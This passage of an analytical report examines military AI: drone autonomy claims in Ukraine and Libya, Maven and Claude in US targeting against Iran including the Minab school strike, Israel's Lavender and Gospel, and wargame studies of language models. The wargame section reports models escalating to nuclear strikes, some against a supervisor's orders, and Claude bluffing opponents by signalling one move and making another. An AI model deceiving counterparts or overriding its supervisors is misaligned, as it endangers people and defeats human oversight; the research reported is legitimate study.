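The six drones over Zaporizhzhia probably each had the same instructions and were not a swarm, in which drones exchange information and adjust to one another. They weren't transmitting, so they couldn't coordinate by radio.

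CSIS found only small experiments with real swarms in early 2025. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people operated all of them remotely. Swarms are difficult partly because jamming cuts the links they need. Expert adds that each drone has limited computing power, and that operators have to leave more decisions to the software as they supervise more drones.

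### Older claims of fully autonomous attacks

Many articles date the first autonomous killing to Libya in March 2020. Their source is *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), a report by the UN group that monitors sanctions for the Security Council. The key passage, reproduced in ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes how uncrewed aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down retreating troops, and states that these systems could attack without a data link to an operator.

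The "or" leaves open which weapons did the hunting, and the sentence about the data link describes only what the Kargu-2 could do. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel doesn't say for certain that such a weapon killed anyone. The Turkish manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone can strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. A manufacturer has its own reasons to deny this, but the passage is too vague to establish that an autonomous attack took place.

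Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a mid-2024 test near Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, in which ten drones reportedly cut their links, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, and Ukraine has not confirmed it. McAuliffe, apparently discussing the same test, notes reports that the drones were following a program, so they may not have selected the targets themselves.

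In July 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently been removed as Ukraine's defence minister, said that in occupied Crimea Ukraine had used a drone that chooses targets with no link to a pilot. He said Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone.

A weapon doesn't need modern AI to choose a target within an assigned area. In *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, Justin Bronk of RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes how operators give Britain's Brimstone missile a target area, where it finds and attacks vehicles by itself. Experts believe Britain has supplied Ukraine with the version that can do this.

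### Who chose what

| Case | Sets the goal | Chooses the target | Carries out the attack | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | People | Software | Software | Long public record |
| Bumblebee at Borysivka | People | Pilot and navigator | Software | Crew's account, video |
| SkyFall interceptor | People | Pilot, after software spots it | Software, after the pilot's order | Test in front of a reporter |
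| Molniya at Zaporizhzhia | People | People chose the station, software probably the object | Software | Wreckage and code, as Ukrainian officials describe them |
| V2U | People | Possibly software | Software | Ukrainian analysis of wreckage |
| Ukrainian drone in Crimea | People | Software | Software | Former minister's statement |
| Drones near Chasiv Yar | People | Software or a preset program | Software | One developer |
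| Kargu-2 in Libya | People | Unclear | Unclear | One passage in a UN report |

Evidence is weakest for the most autonomous weapons. A piloted drone leaves video and a witness, while one that flies alone may leave only wreckage, and only if it doesn't explode completely. Investigators could read the Molniya's code because it was unencrypted. Ukrainian companies encrypt theirs, so Russian investigators would learn less from a Ukrainian drone, and the publicly known cases are probably skewed towards Russian drones. Developers may also exaggerate autonomy to win customers, and governments that have promised human control may play it down.

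Several of the reasons theorists give for autonomy are evident in Ukraine, including jamming, risk to soldiers and a shortage of operators. Russia formed a unit called Rubicon to hunt Ukrainian drone operators, and RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield* reports that Ukraine responded by seeking more autonomy. SkyFall can build 50,000 interceptors a month but finds it harder to train enough skilled pilots, and each pilot still handles one mission at a time.

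These pressures have made autonomy routine in the last seconds of flight. Militaries have also begun to use it to choose targets, though there are few confirmed examples, and in most of them people first picked an area or object. One remaining obstacle is telling friendly soldiers from enemy ones. Even with jamming, an army doesn't have to solve this problem as long as a pilot can choose the target before the link fails.

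Varenikova watched SkyFall test software that can pick out people. Team members walked around a forest clearing pretending to be Russian soldiers, and the drone's targeting system locked on to one of them and waited for the pilot's order. Company officials and commanders stress that the pilot's order is required, but Varenikova considers this requirement an ethical limit and no longer a technical one.

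## Observation: AI in planning and targeting in Iran and Gaza

What the public knows about the software that helps headquarters choose targets, both in the Iran war of 2026 and in Gaza, comes mainly from officials who praise it, officers who talk to journalists anonymously, and inquiries into strikes that went wrong. Investigators can examine the wreckage, and sometimes the code, of a drone that attacks without a pilot, but the remains of a missile don't show whether a person or a program put its target on the list.

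### From transport schedules to target lists

During the 1991 Gulf War, the US military used an AI planner called DART (Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool) to schedule transport. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, DART handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at a time, and produced in hours a plan that would have taken weeks with older methods.

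DART's plans were fairly easy to check. A planner can see before departure that a schedule puts more tanks on a ship than will fit, and if the schedule is wrong, the tanks arrive late. Errors in a target list can be harder to catch, because a wrong entry can look ordinary until after the strike.

The Pentagon's Project Maven began in 2017 as a narrow effort to train software to alert intelligence analysts when something of interest appeared in drone video. Analysts had been spending sixteen-hour days watching the footage, the Pentagon's AI chief told Congress in May (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*). Google was the first AI contractor but declined to renew its contract after more than 3,000 employees protested in 2018. Palantir, a data-analysis company, later became the main contractor for what is now the Maven Smart System (Pigman (2026), in *AI at war*).

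Even when AI correctly detects a vehicle, a commander still has to work out who is in it, as an early case shows. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human analysts had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) identifies the occupants as three farm workers on their way home from an olive press. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim.

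### How Maven turns data into a strike

Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, gives the fullest account of the current system, drawing on a talk that Stanley gave in March. It works roughly like this:

1. Maven takes in radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other intelligence, and combines them in one picture of the battlefield.
2. Software marks possible targets, and an operator moves them into a queue for commanders to consider.
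3. The system sorts the targets by type and ranks them by importance.
4. It finds the friendly unit best placed to strike each one.
5. It proposes courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions.
6. A commander chooses an option by clicking on the screen.
7. After the strike, the system reviews damage reports and produces a new target list within minutes.

Staff used to do this work across eight or nine separate systems and moved detections between them by hand.

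Anthropic's Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. According to Pigman, many more people could use the system once language models let them type requests in ordinary language. Klare reports that commanders can ask for lists of radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers, ranked by strategic importance. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that Maven and Claude suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, with precise coordinates and an order of priority.

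The last step leads back to the third, so the system already has most of an agent's loop, but a person makes the choice in step 6. The ranking is the part closest to war planning because it depends on the campaign's aim. The published accounts don't explain where Claude's criteria for importance came from.

The detections are also unreliable. According to Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Maven recognises objects correctly roughly 60% of the time. A person can catch many of these mistakes by looking at the picture, but mistakes in a ranking are harder to spot.

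### The pace of the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The American operation, Epic Fury, hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded it as head of US Central Command, said this was nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" strikes that opened the Iraq war in 2003.

| Period | Targets the US struck | Average per day |
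|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
| First 100 hours | Nearly 2,000 | About 480 |
| First 38 days | Over 13,000 | About 340 |

The pace fell to around 300 a day after the first day, which suggests that much of the opening attack came from a list that people had prepared before the war. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets on that first day. The public evidence doesn't establish that Claude found a thousand new targets in a day. That would have transferred much more judgment to software than ranking targets that analysts had found over many years, which is useful clerical work.

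Cooper said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and Hegseth later told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) explains that the law holds commanders responsible for those decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain they may use AI. Both statements can therefore be true even if software did nearly all the work before a human made the final decision.

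Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers at Newcastle University, thinks the attack would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" at this speed and volume without AI. He told Angelo (2026), in *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*, that in the Second World War and Vietnam, up to six months could pass between collecting intelligence and bombing a target. "Impossible" seems too strong, since in 2003 planners without language models managed about half as many strikes on the first day, though they needed a lot more staff.

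### Twenty people and 29 minutes

Several years before the Iran war, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven in a demonstration in which 20 people did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. These figures come from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and measure labour rather than accuracy. AI can't account for the whole difference, because computers and networks also improved greatly after 2003. The size of the staff that ran the Iran campaign is not public.

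Many people who heard about the Iran campaign asked how anyone could have checked so many targets. A thousand a day is one every 86 seconds. But reviewers can work in parallel. If 20 were on duty around the clock (an assumed number), each would have about 29 minutes per target. In eight-hour shifts, that would take 60 people. More generally:

minutes per review = 1,440 × reviewers on duty × days available ÷ (targets × reviews per target)

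| Targets | Days available | Reviewers on duty | Reviews per target | Minutes per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 5 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 20 | 1 | 86 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 6 |

The figure in the last row comes from the book *Project Maven*, which Kane and Chaudhry cite for the claim that the program can now support 5,000 targets in a single day.

The tempo of the strikes is therefore almost no evidence of how carefully people checked the targets. A headquarters can hit 1,000 targets at the same pace whether people studied each one for an hour and a half or only glanced at it. In his testimony, Stanley credits AI with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and also with cutting the time to synchronise targeting from weeks to hours. These are presumably different steps, but he doesn't say which of them include human review.

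### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, while classes were in session. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) relays witness accounts that Drop Site News collected. A preschool teacher told her class of five- and six-year-olds to get under their desks after the first explosion shattered the windows. After another strike, she led them out to the street and told them not to look back at the burning school.

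Drop Site counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Other counts range from just over 150 to 175, and Iran has said that 168 children died. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* calls the strike the American military targeting error that has killed the most children this century.

The building had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. By the time of the strike it had its own walls and entrances and a playground, all visible from above. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool wasn't connected to the database the military uses to develop targets. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, this database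 dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Reuters later found the school in Iranian business listings.

The target went through several human reviews. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which relies largely on Bloomberg's reporting, lists intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders as the reviewers. All of them apparently remained confident that the site was military. Diplomatic talks had collapsed shortly before the war, so planners had only days to assess more than 1,000 targets. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and the team did not look at Minab.

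Several reviews offer much less protection than they seem to when they all rely on the same source. Five reviewers who each catch half of all wrongly classified buildings would together miss only about 3% if they checked independently. If all five accepted the same database entry, they would miss half, because the last four reviews would add nothing. An extra hour of study would not have helped much unless someone used it to look at a new photograph.

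### What part AI played

Early accounts mostly did not blame AI. On 11 March the New York Times reported that officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. A week later, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former officials blamed the people who had compiled the target lists. They said the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, while a fixed site such as the Minab compound would have come from a list that Central Command had kept for decades. They thought AI would have been less likely to make this error, because it could have compared old and new satellite images or searched the internet.

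Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had found three contributing causes: flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on AI. Some personnel had expected Maven to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence behind a target. Palantir said that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. After the strike, according to Bloomberg, Palantir added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence and look for reasons to disqualify a target.

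These accounts are more compatible than the headlines suggest. AI might have caught the mistake if someone had used it to check, and staff might have checked less carefully because they assumed it was already doing so. Relying on software for a check it never performed would be a form of automation bias.

| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | An initial US inquiry found US forces likely responsible; a UN mission agrees |
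| The target data was outdated | Several news organisations report this, citing officials |
| Staff relied too much on AI | Bloomberg's account of an unpublished inquiry; Palantir denies that its software was at fault |
| Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target | Not established |

Klare adds to the uncertainty in the last row. He reports a preliminary assessment that the site went onto an "AI-generated target list" without adequate human supervision, but also says AI's role in the strike is unclear. Software may have highly ranked an entry that people had written years earlier.

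Armed forces can make this kind of mistake without modern AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which planners had mistaken for a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that none of the databases used to check targets had the embassy's correct location.

### Investigations and a hearing

President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry pointed to US forces, and the Pentagon then opened a fuller investigation. According to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* found that even the leaders of the House defence committee didn't know how the military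 was using AI against Iran.

In July, a group of Democratic senators demanded the findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN found that the Pentagon had delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By mid-October, officials said the main investigation had been nearly complete for months, but Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the November elections. Officially, the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. Draft defence bills in both houses would force it to hand over the report. According to a Russian news summary of an article in The Atlantic, the Pentagon had still not stated the cause by 22 November.

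On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing in Washington on AI targeting. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, because targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it. Minab is better evidence that human approval may not be enough than that speed is the reason. Reviewers were short of time, but they also lacked a 2019 note that was stored in another system.

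A day later, a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The mission concluded that the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission also said American forces had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify it properly. If that is right, the old database entry is only part of the explanation. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact, and that the US government rejected its findings.

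### Lavender and the Gospel

In Minab the error concerned a building. In Gaza, Israeli officers described software that assessed people.

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers he had interviewed, in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. The officers said a system called Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It used signs such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

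The officers said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names, found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time, and approved it for wide use. After that, an officer might spend 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a target entered his family home. To kill a junior militant, the army would accept the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians.

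One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could get through all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it had only loose links to militants or none. Checking that the target was a man would catch women on the list, but not men who shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone.

A second system, the Gospel, recommends buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's general staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new machine produced 100 a day.

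The army acknowledged using the Gospel but rejected the account of Lavender. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. Part of this dispute is about wording, since a database that ranks people by suspicion could fit either description, but only the army's records could settle what analysts did with the results.

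Later reporting supports some of the officers' claims about the rules. The New York Times found in December 2024 that an order from the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database that listed about 8,900 named militants as dead or probably dead as of May. By then, Gaza's health ministry had counted some 53,000 deaths, so named militants made up about 17%. The army disputed the figures, and the true share could be higher because the database couldn't include militants whom nobody had identified. Neither report shows how many people died in strikes that began with a recommendation from Lavender.

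Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, said in GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* that Israeli operators accepted the machine's recommendations "pretty uncritically" after the army was satisfied with the margin of error in tests. If the officers' account is accurate, people made the most important decisions: how many errors to tolerate, how many civilians to put at risk, and how long to review each name. Those decisions would have killed many civilians even if people had compiled the lists, but Lavender supplied enough names to apply them to tens of thousands of people.

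### The case for faster planning

CSET argues that such software has benefits well beyond picking targets, and examines two military processes that depend on large amounts of scattered data.

One is the supply of ammunition to Army artillery and missile units. The other is the Joint Air Tasking Cycle, which takes 72 hours to plan each day's flights. CSET thinks AI could make both faster and more flexible, with fewer staff and no loss of quality or human judgment. In the example of the strait, if the neighbour moves its launchers every night, a plan that staff began three days earlier may send aircraft to places the launchers have left. A shorter cycle would waste fewer flights and might spare civilians who moved into an area after planning began.

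CSET finds that the main obstacle is access to data, not writing the software. Much of what a planner needs is in PowerPoint slides and in spreadsheets that only one unit uses. A similar problem helped cause the Minab strike, so a supporter of military AI can reasonably cite the strike as a reason to connect more systems. Some targeting experts want software to compare every target with public maps and flag anything odd. If such a check flagged 2% of 13,000 targets, people would have 260 to examine. At an hour each, that would take about 33 eight-hour shifts, which is a small amount of work even in a hurried war.

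The case studies describe what AI could do rather than what it has done. CSET acknowledges that the changes would bring new risks. It recommends deploying the tools to command centres during real operations, which means staff would discover the tools' faults while using them on real targets.

### The critics' case

Kane and Chaudhry share CSET's enthusiasm for adopting AI but think testing has fallen behind. In May the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers on its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in staff or facilities to evaluate them. It also missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its main AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry argue that haste undermines adoption, because operators who don't know how a model fails will eventually stop trusting it and work around it.

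Jones fears that AI multiplies errors. Faster targeting can produce more mistakes even if each strike is no more likely to be one. If 1% of entries are wrong, a force that hits 1,000 targets instead of 100 makes ten mistakes instead of one. The harm therefore depends on whether speed leads a force to attack more targets or only to attack the same ones sooner. Outdated records are also more dangerous in a fast campaign, because there is less time to notice the first mistake before others follow.

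Shabibi goes further, arguing that there is no evidence Maven ever made targeting more accurate and that civilian deaths rose after the US military introduced it. The first point is a fair challenge to officials who promise precision. Stanley told Congress that the question is no longer whether AI-enabled warfare works, but his evidence was the number of targets, the number of users and the hours saved, none of which measures accuracy. The second point is weaker, because where American forces fought and the rules they fought under changed in the same years, and either change could have raised or lowered the number of deaths.

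### Missing records and a missing comparison

Investigators would need a record of each decision to learn whether AI made these campaigns more or less careful: who or what first proposed the target, how old the information was, how long each reviewer spent on it, and what they changed. They could then compare targets that software found with targets from the older lists. The Iran campaign was large enough for this comparison, because detecting a fall in the rate of mistaken strikes from 1% to 0.5% takes roughly 4,700 strikes in each group, and the United States made over 13,000.

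Someone would have to examine all those strikes, though, including the ones nobody complained about. Outsiders learn mostly of mistakes that kill many people in places journalists or UN investigators can reach, and a strike on an empty warehouse mistaken for a weapons store may not appear in any count. The two groups of targets would also differ. Militaries rely more on software for moving targets, which are harder to identify, so the software could look worse than the old lists even if it improved every decision it was used for.

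A fairer comparison would be an exercise in which two staffs receive the same intelligence and only one has Maven. The organisers could plant outdated entries, such as a school still listed as a barracks, and count how many each staff catches. They would have to plant only a few, because officers who suspect a test will check more carefully than they would on the first night of a war.

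## Experiments on models: language models in simulated crises

Researchers can run wargames in which language models play the leaders of rival states and decide whether to negotiate, threaten or attack. This is easier than running two headquarters staffs against each other in an exercise, which would take a lot of officers' time. In most of the early experiments the models escalated readily, sometimes to nuclear war. It is still unclear how much of the escalation comes from the models and how much from the rules of the games.

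### The 2024 experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had a single model play eight invented nations at once, each with its own history and aims. Over 14 simulated days, each nation picked from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and a language model simulated the consequences. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and ran each simulation ten times.

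All five models escalated early on, and none had calmed the situation by the end. Some of the jumps were sudden and followed no pattern the researchers could predict. Nuclear strikes were rare. The most violent model was GPT-4-Base, the only one that developers had not trained with human ratings of its answers. This suggests that such training restrains models, although one model without it is a small sample. Ten runs are also too few to measure rare events, because an event that happens in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of not appearing in any of the ten.

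Newer models did not clearly do better. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar behaviour in 12 later models. Some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not prevent it.

Neither study shows whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared models with national security experts. The version presented at a 2024 conference had 107 players in 21 teams. Each team advised the US president in a crisis near Taiwan, where a carrier group faced a crowd of Chinese militia boats. The teams first set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon, then planned a response after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played the same game separately, 80 times for each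 set-up.

The models and the experts did not differ significantly on about half of the 21 possible actions. In the first move, the models were more likely to escalate, and GPT-3.5 in particular tended to let the weapon fire by itself. The second move showed no clear pattern. The researchers conclude that models "can be more aggressive". Some later summaries of their work make a stronger claim.

When the researchers described every simulated player as a strict pacifist, or every one as an aggressive sociopath, the decisions did not change measurably. Adding the president's priorities did change them. The priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. Despite the third priority, GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese vessels in about 17 more games out of every 100. GPT-4 did not fire more often, but it chose some of the options for holding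 fire less often.

### Payne's tournament

The later debate is mostly about *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

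Each turn had three stages:

1. The model assessed the situation, its rival's honesty and its own judgment.
2. It forecast the rival's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do (the signal) and chose what it would really do (the action).

Both sides chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 options. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers the game used to compare them.

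| Value on the ladder | Options |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return to the positions held before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Diplomatic protests, sanctions and conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signals, demonstrations and threats |
| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes short of all-out war |
| 850 to 950 | Final threats of a strategic nuclear attack |
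| 1000 | Strategic nuclear war |

In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on or near the battlefield. The exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, which lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Models threatened strategic attacks in 76% of games, and all-out nuclear war occurred in three. No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest option they chose, returning to the starting positions, made up about 7% of all choices.

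The models made nuclear strikes in 95% of games, but these strikes were a much smaller share of their moves. Out of roughly 650 choices, Payne counts 28 that were a tactical nuclear strike or worse and were followed by another turn. This count omits choices made on the last turn of a game, but even if both sides had chosen such a strike on the last turn of every game, the share would be only about 11%. The share of games is much higher because each game contains about 31 choices. If each choice had a 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, 96% of games would include at least one.

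The models also deceived each other without being told to. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. At higher stakes, it usually went further than it had signaled. The game invited bluffing by asking for a signal and an action separately, but Claude still had to work out when a bluff would help. Opponents backed down after only 4 of the 28 strikes.

### What deadlines changed

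Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory would win, but half of them ended well before that because one side had already gained a decisive lead. The models' results reversed. (The table leaves out games that a model played against itself.)

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
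|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of them and lost ground to rivals that had learned it wouldn't respond. With a deadline, it used them in every game. In one game, it was mostly restrained for 18 turns, and Gemini came to treat its threats as a bluff. GPT-5.2 then ordered a series of nuclear strikes on the nineteenth of 20 turns. A safety test without a deadline would have missed this behavior.

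However, the games with a deadline also had different stories from those without one. The games without a deadline were about the loyalty of allies and shifts in the balance of power. The games with one included a government facing overthrow, a winner-take-all contest for minerals, and a rival about to launch a nuclear first strike. Players in the first-strike game read in their briefing that success "requires decisive nuclear action", so a model that used nuclear weapons there was partly following instructions. Payne acknowledges that the study can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. GPT-5.2 reportedly held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike game that didn't enforce the deadline, but there are no figures for those rounds.

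### The accident rule

The main criticism of the study concerns a rule meant to simulate the fog of war. Whenever a side chose nuclear signalling or anything above it, there was a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of an accident, depending on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. An accident always moved the action one to three steps up the ladder, and only the side that had the accident knew about it. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

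The rule caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In one, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, at 950 on the ladder. In the other, it had chosen the series of strikes on turn 19, at 725. The game raised both to 1000. Only Gemini chose all-out war, on the fourth turn of a first-strike game. Payne reports all this, but also writes that GPT had "proved willing" to reach the top of the ladder. Its choices don't show that.

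The accidents may also have affected the 95% figure. A jump of three steps turns "nuclear posturing", in which a side only moves its weapons forward, into a tactical strike. Suppose the chance of an accident is 10% and jumps of one, two and three steps are equally likely. A side that postures for 15 turns then has a 40% chance of firing a nuclear weapon by accident. The counts of all-out war include accidents, so the counts of tactical strikes may include them too. Since the code and full results are public, anyone could recount the strikes using only the models' choices.

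A recount would probably lower the figure without overturning the study, because the rule about accidents doesn't explain the models' own choices. GPT-5.2 had already chosen a nuclear campaign at 725. How the models handled accidents deserves more attention than the count of wars. The game prompted them to consider telling their rivals when an escalation was unintended, but none ever did, and their rivals took the accidents for deliberate aggression. Governments set up hotlines to prevent this kind of misunderstanding.

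### Training text or the rules of the game

There are two main explanations for the models' readiness to use nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, think it comes from the training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve. Governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private, where they never become training data. Little has been written on how to end a nuclear war early or accept a defeat. A model trained on these texts would learn many more reasons to escalate than to stop.

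Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory suspect that the escalation may come from how the games are designed. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes three versions of a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. In the first, the models set their own aims and avoided war, although there were nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides still found a way out of the crisis. In the third, the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

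League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. If they had run the second and third versions three times each, and nuclear weapons had appeared in every run of one and none of the other, chance alone would divide the six runs that way one time in twenty. They accept that their games can't show which explanation is right. Their players wrote moves in their own words, while Payne's chose from a menu, and that difference could matter as much as the aims.

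Payne's rules support their suspicion. After each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. The victory conditions did not count deaths. If one side launched a major ground attack (80) while the other proposed a ceasefire (−15), the side proposing the ceasefire lost territory. The rules also scored a threat of strategic attack as an ordinary nuclear threat until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so a side could gain much territory from its gravest threats only after that happened. Although the models couldn't see the values, they could see which side was gaining territory.

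The models' refusal to make concessions is therefore weak evidence of how they would act if a concession could bring some benefit. But the rules can't fully explain the models' behavior, because GPT-5.2 held back in open-ended games under the same scoring and lost.

### A larger test without a winner

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 151 scenarios with no score to win. The study varied which country the model was advising, added sentences about a threat to the state's survival to some versions, and ran every prompt five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model picked one of five options, from no escalation to using nuclear weapons.

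The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of these answers, and most of those were threats. Gemini was the most likely to recommend using nuclear weapons, though it did so in only 1.9% of its answers, and it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all. The added sentences made three models choose nuclear options more often. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That might reflect a prejudice about North Korea or a sensible reading of its position, but the study can't show which.

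The answers also varied from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. For a third of the prompts, at least two runs differed from the most common answer. A minister who asked such a model only once could get advice that would change if they asked again.

GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear use in no more than 1.9% of these answers, yet in Payne's tournament it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. The first rate is per answer and the second is per game, but that difference alone can't explain so wide a gap.

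### The experiment that would separate the explanations

League and Dawson propose testing one fixed version of a model in one scenario while varying whether the model sets its own aims and whether it picks moves from a menu. Existing studies give a rough idea of each combination.

| | No aim set by the game | Aim set by the game |
|---|---|---|
| **Moves in free text** | League and Dawson, first two versions: demonstrations at most | League and Dawson, third version: nuclear use |
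| **Menu of moves** | Jensen and colleagues: nuclear use in at most 1.9% of answers | Payne: tactical nuclear use in 95% of games |

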